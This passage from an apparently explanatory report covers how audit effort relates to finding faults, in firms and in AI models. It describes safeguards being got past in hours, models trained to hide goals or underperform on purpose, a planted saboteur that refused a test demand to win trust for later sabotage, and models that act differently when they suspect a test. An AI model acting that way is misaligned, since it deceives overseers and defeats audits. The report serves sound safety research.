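Spending longer on those 32 companies would also have missed what may be the larger problem, because an employer that ignored the law altogether would not have been among them. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found posted bias audits from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Complaints might not have exposed those that did, since three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

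The department has since agreed to consult the technology office and to strengthen its reviews of bias audits. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns employers that the department also has more money and staff. If it then finds more violations, the totals won't show whether the extra time or the better method is the cause. It could find out cheaply by having two groups of reviewers check the same companies, one with the workbook and the other with only more hours.

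### Comparisons that could settle it

The most reliable test would be to assign audit length at random, which none of the studies above did. An accreditation body could ask its certifiers to add a day to a random half of their audits. Risky clients would then be equally common in both halves, and any difference in findings would come from the extra day.

ISO/IEC 42006 may have accidentally created a natural experiment. Under its table, a firm with several roles gets a day and a half more audit time if it has 46 people than if it has 45, yet one more employee hardly makes a firm more likely to have faults. If auditors find more nonconformities in firms just above that line than in firms just below it, the extra time is the likely reason.

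That comparison would need about 95 audits on each side of the line to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share that find a major nonconformity, by the formula for telling two rates apart. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, which seems more realistic for 13% more time, would take about 1,500 on each side. No single certifier has that many clients of the right size, but accreditation bodies could pool the results from every step in the table. They would also have to check for certifiers that understate a client's headcount to keep it below the line. An unusually large number of firms with exactly 45 people would be a sign of this.

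South Korea's rules contain similar thresholds, but not all of them are useful. Companies with assets of 2 trillion won or more had to meet the standard hours in full from the first year and also had to start having their internal controls audited, so either requirement could explain a jump in quality at that threshold. The exemption below 20 billion won looks more promising, at least for unlisted companies.

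A certifier that wants an answer sooner could send two teams to the same client, one for five days and the other for ten, without letting them compare notes. Suppose the short audit finds eight faults and the long one finds 12, with six in common. The short audit found six of the long audit's 12 faults, which puts its detection probability at about 50%. The long audit found six of the short audit's eight, or 75%. The client would then have around 16 faults in total (12 ÷ 0.75), of which the two teams together found 14.

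These estimates come out too high if both teams tend to find the same kinds of fault and miss the same kinds. Two teams that only read documents could agree almost perfectly and both miss a biased screening tool. Before the visit, the certifier should therefore plant a few faults of different kinds, such as a made-up complaint that nobody followed up and a test result that doesn't match its data. If neither team finds the mismatched result, the audit probably needs a different method rather than the five extra days.

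## Whether more testing of an AI model finds more

The evidence on whether more effort finds more is much better for AI models than for organisations. No certifier has yet assigned audit lengths at random, but people who test AI models can run similar experiments in an afternoon. They can give a model the same task with a small budget and a large one, restart it from an identical state as often as they like, or plant a fault and see who finds it.

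### Bigger budgets in hacking tests

A model working on a long task reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Testers cap the number of tokens it may use and record a failure if it reaches the cap before finishing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised this cap far above the usual level for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

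The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, going from 30% to 60% would take 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still improving when the testing stopped. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that later models finished the whole attack, but none did so with a budget below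 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt against the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew almost in proportion to that time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. AISI's round figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, suggest a steeper rise, so the exponent is only a rough guide. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most to an auditor of dangerous abilities.

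The cap on tokens can change an audit's conclusion. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A regulator that tested every new model with the same small budget would underestimate both the current danger and how quickly it was growing.

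### Where the curves flatten

More tokens don't help with everything. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models dating from April 2025 to April 2026 on five public tests under the same conditions, and added AISI's data from two hacking tests. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget that testers commonly use and the largest in the study. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

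| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget | Gain, points | Still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Most of the newer models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
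| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| AISI's simulated company network | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. AISI reports that going from one million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software tests by about 25%. The table shows only small gains on those tests because testers already use more than a million tokens on them, so most of that improvement comes before the point where the table starts.

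According to AISI, the results differ because extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model can run a program and try again if it crashes, but it gets no such signal from a medical conversation. The example firm's screening tool is probably closer to the HealthBench case, because it reads a CV once and gives a score. An auditor would learn little by giving it more tokens for each CV, and should spend the money on testing a wider variety of CVs.

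A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On the simulated company network, the oldest of the five models levelled off because it was stuck, and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, points to more of a limit than AISI's hacking results do. It reports that in every release period examined, performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. Both findings can be right if that number keeps rising with newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. AISI also notes that results from METR suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

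An auditor therefore can't use the same budget for every model. It is better to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and to report the score as a minimum if the money runs out first. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" on this principle. For a tester with less money, Irregular suggests considering the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the token cap is too low for success, falls as the cap rises, and climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

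### One long attempt or ten short ones

The detection formula in "How many checks it takes to find a fault" treats effort as a number of separate checks. Someone testing a model can also put all the effort into a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that each used a tenth of it, and counted the ten as a success if at least one succeeded.

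Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions are short, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. If a problem takes a million tokens to solve, a model can't solve it in attempts of 100,000 tokens, no matter how many it gets.

Testers also choose whether to tell the model when its answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, but by only nine when it wasn't. Giving this feedback is more realistic for a hacking test, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

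Counting the best of many answers suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but it is misleading as a measure of how well a tool serves its users, because a user normally gets one answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests.

### Hours to get past the safeguards

Tests of safeguards measure effort in people's time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) announced the findings of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's specialists needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, an increase the government puts at roughly 40-fold. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

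If an auditor had allowed one hour for each model, the older one would have failed and the newer one would probably have passed, though neither was secure. A clean result means little unless the report states how many hours were spent and who spent them. A fixed time limit also goes out of date as models improve. If the next generation improved another 40-fold, the search would take about 33 audit days, and a buyer who still paid for one day would almost certainly get a clean report.

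That forecast extrapolates from only one comparison. Protection varies between companies, and a less skilled team would have needed longer from the start. But the hours are a useful measure of the safeguard itself, since they indicate how much work an attacker of similar skill would face.

### Four teams and a planted flaw

A tester who finds nothing usually can't tell whether there was anything to find, but planting a flaw removes that doubt. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers at Anthropic trained to do whatever it believed would get high grades from reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. For example, it had learned from invented documents that these programs give higher grades to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers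 also trained it not to admit any of this.

Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw then tried to find it.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Training data and the model, but no tool for interpreting its internals | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

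The unsuccessful team worked longer than the other three combined. It identified fewer than 15% of the strange behaviours the flaw caused, and could not rule out the many other explanations for what it saw. Marks and colleagues believe that conversation alone could have revealed the flaw, so more hours might have been enough.

The other teams had to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Someone reading texts at random, at a minute each, would have needed about 500 hours for a 95% chance of seeing one. Team 1's researcher took 90 minutes, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

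The 90-minute figure makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because the organisers had planned a single team with this tool and made the researcher a separate team only after the early success. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison, and the game was easier than a real audit because the training data explicitly described what the model had learned. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to time when the team with the most hours was the only one to fail.

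AISI ran a similar game with models that one of its teams had made to underperform on purpose, and studied ten ways of detecting them. Access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify them, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. ("Whether the auditor and the access matter more than the time" takes up what deeper access is worth.)

### When the auditor is also an AI

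Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the chocolate-loving model to an AI agent with tools for conversation, data search and interpreting internals. A single agent found the flaw 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and having another layer of AI combine their findings raised the rate to 42%.

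If the attempts were independent and someone could always recognise the right answer, four would have been enough to reach about 42%. The agents often fixated on their early ideas, so many of their failures were probably alike, and each extra agent added less than this calculation predicts. The combining step may also have discarded some correct answers.

These rates are for agents from July 2025, which the researchers had developed using the same game. Current models would probably be better auditors, but they might also be better at hiding a flaw.

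Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was correct, with no penalty for wrong ones, though in a real audit someone would have to check every guess.

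The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate. The rate fell to 22.3% with a tool that altered the target's internals to make it more honest, because the target began to confess to faults it didn't have and the auditor followed them up. On the models whose secrecy training was most effective, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

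The tool used could matter far more than the number of investigations. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone and in 15 of 16 with either of the two best tools. At the lower rate, it would take 43 independent investigations by conversation alone to match one investigation with either tool, and they could produce 430 guesses.

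A buyer cannot work out the value of repeating an investigation from the average success rate, because repeats mostly find the easy flaws again. If every flaw had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each investigation, three investigations would find 73% of them. But plain conversation revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, and excessive deference to users in only 17.

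Varying the method works better than repeating the same one. When the auditor could also read summaries from a separate automated testing tool called Petri, it found the deference in 41 of 64 investigations but the concern for animals in only 37. If attempts are independent, two rounds of plain conversation have about a 46% chance of finding the deference, compared with about 74% for one round of each method. The mixed pair is only two or three percentage points less likely than two rounds of plain conversation to find the concern for animals.

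In all these investigations, the auditor could output at most 25,000 tokens, so the results show how much different tools help but not what a longer investigation would find.

### Two thousand conversations and two hours

The most realistic of these experiments combined an AI auditor with a person. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions, as it would before a real release. A researcher who normally works on such audits then judged all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

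The AI auditor working alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two and nearly always marked the individual conversations correctly, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall summary. The harmless models also behaved oddly at times, so their averages were high too. The researcher caught the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

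Generating another 20,000 conversations would not have fixed this. The averages would have become more precise but still looked much the same for the harmful and harmless models. Someone, or a better program, needed to look at the extremes.

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a determined one would be, because the researchers had not trained them to conceal their sabotage. Even so, when a simulated employee demanded that one of them release another AI model without authorisation, it reasoned that the demand might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage. It refused, so only its written reasoning revealed its intent.

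### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

If an AI model gives no bad answers to 900 prompts, its failure rate is probably below one in 300 by the rule of three, but it could still fail on 300 of 90,000 similar prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from the same number of prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a bad answer.

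A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. Every prompt therefore has some probability *p* of producing the behaviour testers are looking for. Testers can estimate *p* by running the prompt many times. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token, they can also calculate the probability of one particular answer directly.

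The more prompts people try, the higher the *p* of the worst one. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular pattern, which statistical theory also predicts for the extremes of many distributions. If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the worst of *n* prompts, then

−log *p*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ.

The tester estimates the constants *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample and then puts in a larger *n*.

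Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, so the tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied it by 0.75. If this pattern continues, it would be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts, a chance of about one in 180, and about 1.27 for a million, a chance of about one in 18. The tester can therefore warn the developer, before seeing any bad answer, that the worst of a million prompts will probably produce one about 5% of the time.

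To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small groups of prompts to forecast the results for large ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all group sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones.

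Those results mostly concern the probability of one specific answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer with the key information as a success and ran each of 10,000 prompts 100 to 500 times. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. Such forecasts are useful as a warning but much too uncertain to prove safety.

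The method has two larger limits. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, so forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean trusting the pattern over six. They also drew both groups from the same source, whereas an attacker who learns from each failure will soon send prompts unlike those in the sample. The approach may suit the example firm's screening tool better, because applicants send broadly similar CVs and mostly don't adapt to the tool's mistakes, though they may start to if advice on getting past it spreads online.

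### A model that suspects a test

Models can sometimes recognise a test, as Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 showed. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur with this ability might behave well throughout an audit and still do damage in real use, a case their experiment didn't cover.

Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* (2025) compares this problem to that of King Lear, who asked his three daughters how much they loved him before dividing his kingdom among them. They knew their shares depended on their answers, and two of them flattered him. Lear could have kept asking the same question without learning anything new.

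Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects 96% of tests. The misbehaviour can then appear only in the other 4%, so it will show up in 0.2% of all tests. An auditor would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it, 25 times the 59 needed if the model never suspected a test. A computer can run that many overnight, so repetition may still work.

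More testing helps only if the tests the model doesn't suspect are as tempting as the others. The model may not suspect them precisely because nothing is at stake. A model asked to tidy a spreadsheet has little reason to suspect a test and little opportunity to do harm. An auditor could run a million more tests like this and find no failures, and by the rule of three the failure rate would seem to be below three in a million.

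However, signs of suspicion don't prove that a test was misleading. A model may suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. It may also suspect a test just as often in real use, which would make the tests representative. To check, the developer has to compare how often the model voices suspicion in tests and in real work, and how its behaviour differs when it does. An auditor who already has thousands of clean results would learn more from that comparison, or from a few tests built from real tasks, than from thousands more of the original tests.

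### What happens to the audit day

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks would cost around $3,550. One person could start them all in a morning, which would appear in an audit-day table as half a day, whether the limit was 50 million tokens or one million.

By contrast, reading all 355 records of those attempts at ten minutes each would take more than seven audit days. People's time becomes the largest part of the effort, and most of it goes into designing the tests and judging the results. AI can take over some of this work too. Bricken and colleagues built an agent that writes tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations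 at a time and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it left many suspicious conversations for a person to review.

Computing gets expensive as tasks get longer. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the highest price AISI paid per attempt, a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and five attempts at each of 71 tasks of that size would cost up to $426,000. That is within the estimated price range of a whole audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

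A contract for testing a model should therefore specify at least the tokens allowed per attempt, the number of attempts, the variety of tests and the hours of skilled review. McFadyen and colleagues also want testers to publish scores across a range of budgets, which would let a buyer see whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

The example firm would need only about two days of an auditor's time. The auditor could spend the first day writing varied pairs of matched CVs, have the screening tool score them overnight, and spend the second day reading the pairs with the largest score differences. Testing ten times as many CVs would add very little to the auditor's time, but a new kind of test, such as CVs with career breaks or foreign qualifications, would take another morning to think through.

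## Whether risk can be rated before the audit

A certifier has to quote a price before anyone visits the client. To scale the audit to risk, it needs to know how risky the client's systems are, but it can't find out without examining them. If the example firm describes its screening tool as an aid that sorts CVs for a recruiter, the tool may get a few hours of audit time. If the recruiter never opens the low-ranked CVs, the tool needs several days, but an auditor might need that long to discover this.

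In the US government's public inventory of its own AI systems, the Department of Homeland Security lists a résumé-screening tool that it already uses and classes as high-impact. Where the entry should describe possible harms, it has a promise that they "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", according to Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. Scaling audit effort by capability has the same problem (see "The case for capability").

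Under the EU's AI Act, lawmakers rate the risk of different kinds of use in advance, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. They can rate hiring tools as riskier than room-booking tools without examining any particular tool. The company that sells a system then usually decides which kind of use it belongs to.

### Where targeting has worked

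The best evidence that inspectors can rate risk in advance comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so they have to choose which ones to visit. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by their reported injury rates and sent inspectors to those with the highest rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random, which let researchers compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection.

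Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each OSHA inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, they also estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), a later article by the same authors, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

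The estimates are less certain than they sound. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance found a fall of only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, and narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure is conservative because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces in the comparison group. The gain from better targeting is also uncertain because it is a calculation, and OSHA never tried the new rule. But when Johnson and colleagues trained models only on data from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists for 2007 to 2010, the calculated benefits were similar, so the method doesn't depend on hindsight.

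In September and October 2014, Chicago tested whether a predictive model could improve the order of its food inspections. Inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found critical violations at 258, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*. Analysts then simulated the order the model would have chosen. Inspectors following it would have found 69% of the violators in the first half of the work, compared with 55% in practice, and reached violators about seven and a half days earlier on average, the Public Health Accreditation Board reports. In a random order, they would have found about 50%, so their usual order was only slightly better than chance. The trial could show only that the model improved the order of visits, because both orders covered the same establishments.

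Both agencies had records that AI auditors lack. Chicago had the results of nearly 100,000 earlier inspections, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. OSHA surveyed at least 60,000 workplaces a year and could count their injuries. Nobody has comparable counts of applicants whom hiring tools wrongly rejected. OSHA's ranking for 2008 also used injuries from 2006. A delay like that would make a rating nearly useless for a tool whose underlying model changes every few months.

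### Sorting AI systems into classes

Without such records, people have to rate AI systems by reading legal definitions, which often leaves them unsure. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study, rated more than 100 business systems under drafts of the law. In that study, 18% of systems were clearly high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

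*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used the final text of the law. Five language models voted on the risk class of each product offered by 628 German AI startups, and two people reviewed the votes. They couldn't classify 69 startups, or 11%, from public descriptions. One sold software that predicts battery behavior, which might be high-risk, but only if it performs a safety function. The unclear share was smaller than in the earlier study, but the two studies examined different companies in different ways, so the difference doesn't prove that the final law is clearer.

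Of the remaining 559 startups, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. This doesn't refute the European Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, although the institute concludes that it does. The institute counted startups by their riskiest product, and the startups had about four products each. If high-risk products were spread among them at random, about 7% of products would put a quarter of startups in the high-risk class. The true share of products is probably higher, because a company with one high-risk product is more likely to have another.

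The models and the reviewers agreed on 89.6% of the startups. In nearly all their disagreements, the reviewers gave the lower rating. The models rated 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers lowered 55 of those and raised none. The reviewers saw the models' answers first, so the 89.6% measures how often they accepted an answer, not how often two experts would agree independently. The reviewers also left out the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Including it would have created more room for disagreement.

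Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched employees of one very large company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Five of the ten people in the first group who gave feedback felt confident using it without help. In a second group of 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Many struggled with the term "safety component", which has different definitions in different EU laws. The study didn't check whether the employees' answers were right, so some confident employees may have been wrong.

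The Commission's guidelines on these questions were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Clearer definitions would help with terms like "safety component", but they wouldn't show how a customer actually uses a product.

### Rating oneself out of a duty

People who are honestly confused about a system's risk should sometimes rate it too high and sometimes too low. When they also bear the cost of the rating, they have a reason to choose the lower one if in doubt.

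Das and colleagues tracked US federal AI systems across the 2024 and 2025 annual inventories. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top class in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of them. The other 16 went into a middle category that requires a written justification. The Department of Justice gave the same one-sentence justification for all 32 of its entries in that category.

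Some of the new ratings may be correct, and the government had merged two older categories into one in the meantime. But a lower rating also frees the agency from reporting on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals, so the public loses the information it would need to challenge the rating. Within the Justice Department, one office classed a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending as high-impact, while the Bureau of Prisons didn't class the same tool that way.

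New York City's hiring law gives private employers similar freedom. An employer needs a bias audit only if the tool's score outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgement. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical tools and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Nearly all the posted audits showed every group's selection rate above 80% of the highest group's, the usual threshold for flagging possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

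The AI Act has a partial safeguard. A provider that claims the exemption for a listed use must write down its reasons, which authorities may ask to see, and register the system in an EU database, which gives inspectors a list of exemption claims to check. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but lawmakers kept it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). But a provider that decides its tool isn't on the list of high-risk uses doesn't have to register it.

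A low risk rating can save a company a lot of money. A 2021 study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into compliance, including setting up the necessary systems. In certification, the client supplies most of the facts behind the rating, and a certifier that wants the contract has little reason to dispute a low one.

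### Which measure is easiest to bend

All four measures of audit effort depend on information from the client, but outsiders can check some of it much more easily.

| Measure | How an outsider can check it | How a client can bend it | What the client gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Compare it with payroll and contracts | Leave out people whose work is repetitive or only loosely connected with AI | In the case where 240 staff became 98, 22% fewer days |
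| Number of systems | Compare it with purchases, user accounts and permissions | Present two tools as one platform | Usually a day or two per tool |
| Capability | Rerun the tests with skilled elicitation | Test carelessly, or train the model to score badly on the chosen measure | At least $400,000 if the audit falls from AAL-2 to AAL-1 |
| Risk | Find out how people use the system and who is affected | Describe the system as merely advisory | The whole audit, if low-risk systems get none |

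Headcount is the easiest to check, and companies gain the least by cheating on it, because audit days rise slowly with staff numbers. Checking capability requires expensive experts, but only a few developers train frontier models, so a regulator could afford to have outsiders test every one. Risk ratings are the hardest to check, because there may be thousands of them and each depends on what happens inside a different company.

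A regulator can reduce the reward for a low rating by making the steps between tiers smaller. If a low-risk system gets one day of auditing and a high-risk system gets five, a false low rating saves four days, and the auditor still has a day to notice it.

### Rating in stages

An auditor can improve on the client's own rating without a full audit. Certification audits already begin with a document review, and the auditor could use part of that review to rate each system. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people classified systems more confidently when they had first described the inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. For the screening tool, the auditor could also ask for a month's record of how often a recruiter overruled it. If the firm has no such record, the auditor should assume that nobody overrules the tool.

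Until that review is finished, each system needs a provisional rating. Several US Department of Energy entries went into the middle category on the grounds that their "impact has not been determined", which exempted them from the high-impact questions. An auditor would be safer treating an undetermined system as high-risk. The German startup study gives a rough idea of the extra work this would create. Its reviewers lowered 55 of the models' high-risk ratings, and if they were right, a cautious first sort would send about one startup in ten to a closer look it didn't need.

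The systems rated lowest-risk also need checking. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting by reported injury rates sends inspectors to some firms that comply fully and misses dangerous ones that report inaccurately. OSHA therefore added some workplaces that had reported very low injury rates, or hadn't answered its survey, to its inspection list each year. It also compared a random sample of survey answers with employers' injury logs and imposed large fines for false answers. Johnson and colleagues report that these checks found little misreporting.

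### What a 5% check recovers

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 AI systems and never audits the ones rated low-risk. The following assumptions are invented to show the arithmetic:

- 200 systems are truly high-risk. Providers rate 20 of them low and rate everything else correctly, so the low tier has 820 systems.
- Only truly high-risk systems have serious faults. One in five has a single serious fault, whether or not its rating is correct, which makes 40 faults in all and four in the low tier.
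- A full audit takes five days, has an 80% chance of finding a fault and always exposes a wrong rating.

If *m* is the share of high-risk systems rated low, *d* the detection probability and *c* the share of the low tier that the regulator checks at random, the share of serious faults that goes unseen is

1 − *d* × (1 − *m* + *m* × *c*).

Without random checks of the low tier, the regulator misses 28% of the faults. Twenty percentage points of that come from the limits of the audits and eight from wrong ratings. With perfect audits, it would still miss 10% because of wrong ratings. Checking a random 5% of the low tier, or 41 systems, lowers the share missed only to 27.6%. If the regulator repeated the check every year, it would find one extra fault about every six years and need 23% more audit days.

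A clean result would not be very reassuring either. There is about a 35% chance that none of the 41 systems has a wrong rating. By the rule of three, 41 clean checks show only that fewer than about 60 of the 820 ratings are wrong.

The check does so little because it takes five days per system, when the regulator first needs to know only whether the rating is right. Suppose a half-day review can establish that, and the regulator fully audits only the systems found to be wrongly rated. Suppose also that 100 providers in the low tier claimed an exemption, and that all 20 wrong ratings belong to their systems.

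| Check of the low tier | Audit days | Wrong ratings found | Serious faults found, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits of a random 5% | 205 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Half-day reviews of a random half, then full audits where needed | 255 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Half-day reviews of all exemption claims, then full audits where needed | 150 | 20 | 3.2 |

The last method is by far the best under these assumptions, but providers would learn to get around it. If inspectors looked only at exemption claims, a dishonest provider would claim instead that its tool wasn't on the list of high-risk uses. The regulator should therefore keep some random checks across the whole tier.

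Random checks can also deter false ratings, but only if the penalty is high enough. A provider that saves €216,000 by rating its product low and faces a 5% chance of a check would gain on average unless the penalty exceeded about €4.3 million.

A 5% check becomes much more useful if the regulator follows up on what it finds. The check has about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 20 wrong ratings. If all 20 providers used the same excuse, such as claiming that a recruiter makes every decision, one discovery could lead the regulator to audit all of them. The expected number of faults found would then rise from 0.2 to about two.

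A single client's audit can work the same way. The example firm's contract could include three reserve days, for use only if the first-stage review shows that a system is riskier than the firm said. An auditor who charges by the day would have a reason to use them every time, so the contract should list the findings that justify using them, such as that a recruiter never overrules the screening tool.

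## Whether the auditor and the access matter more than the time

An auditor who stays longer may not find more faults or report them, though rules on audit time are based on the assumption that they will. An auditor whose next contract depends on the client may leave a fault out of the report, and one without the right training may not recognise it. An auditor who can't see the relevant records won't find a fault in them, however long the audit lasts. If these problems are common, whoever orders an audit should settle who does it, who pays and what the auditors may see before arguing about the number of days.

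### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as the client of a certification body does.

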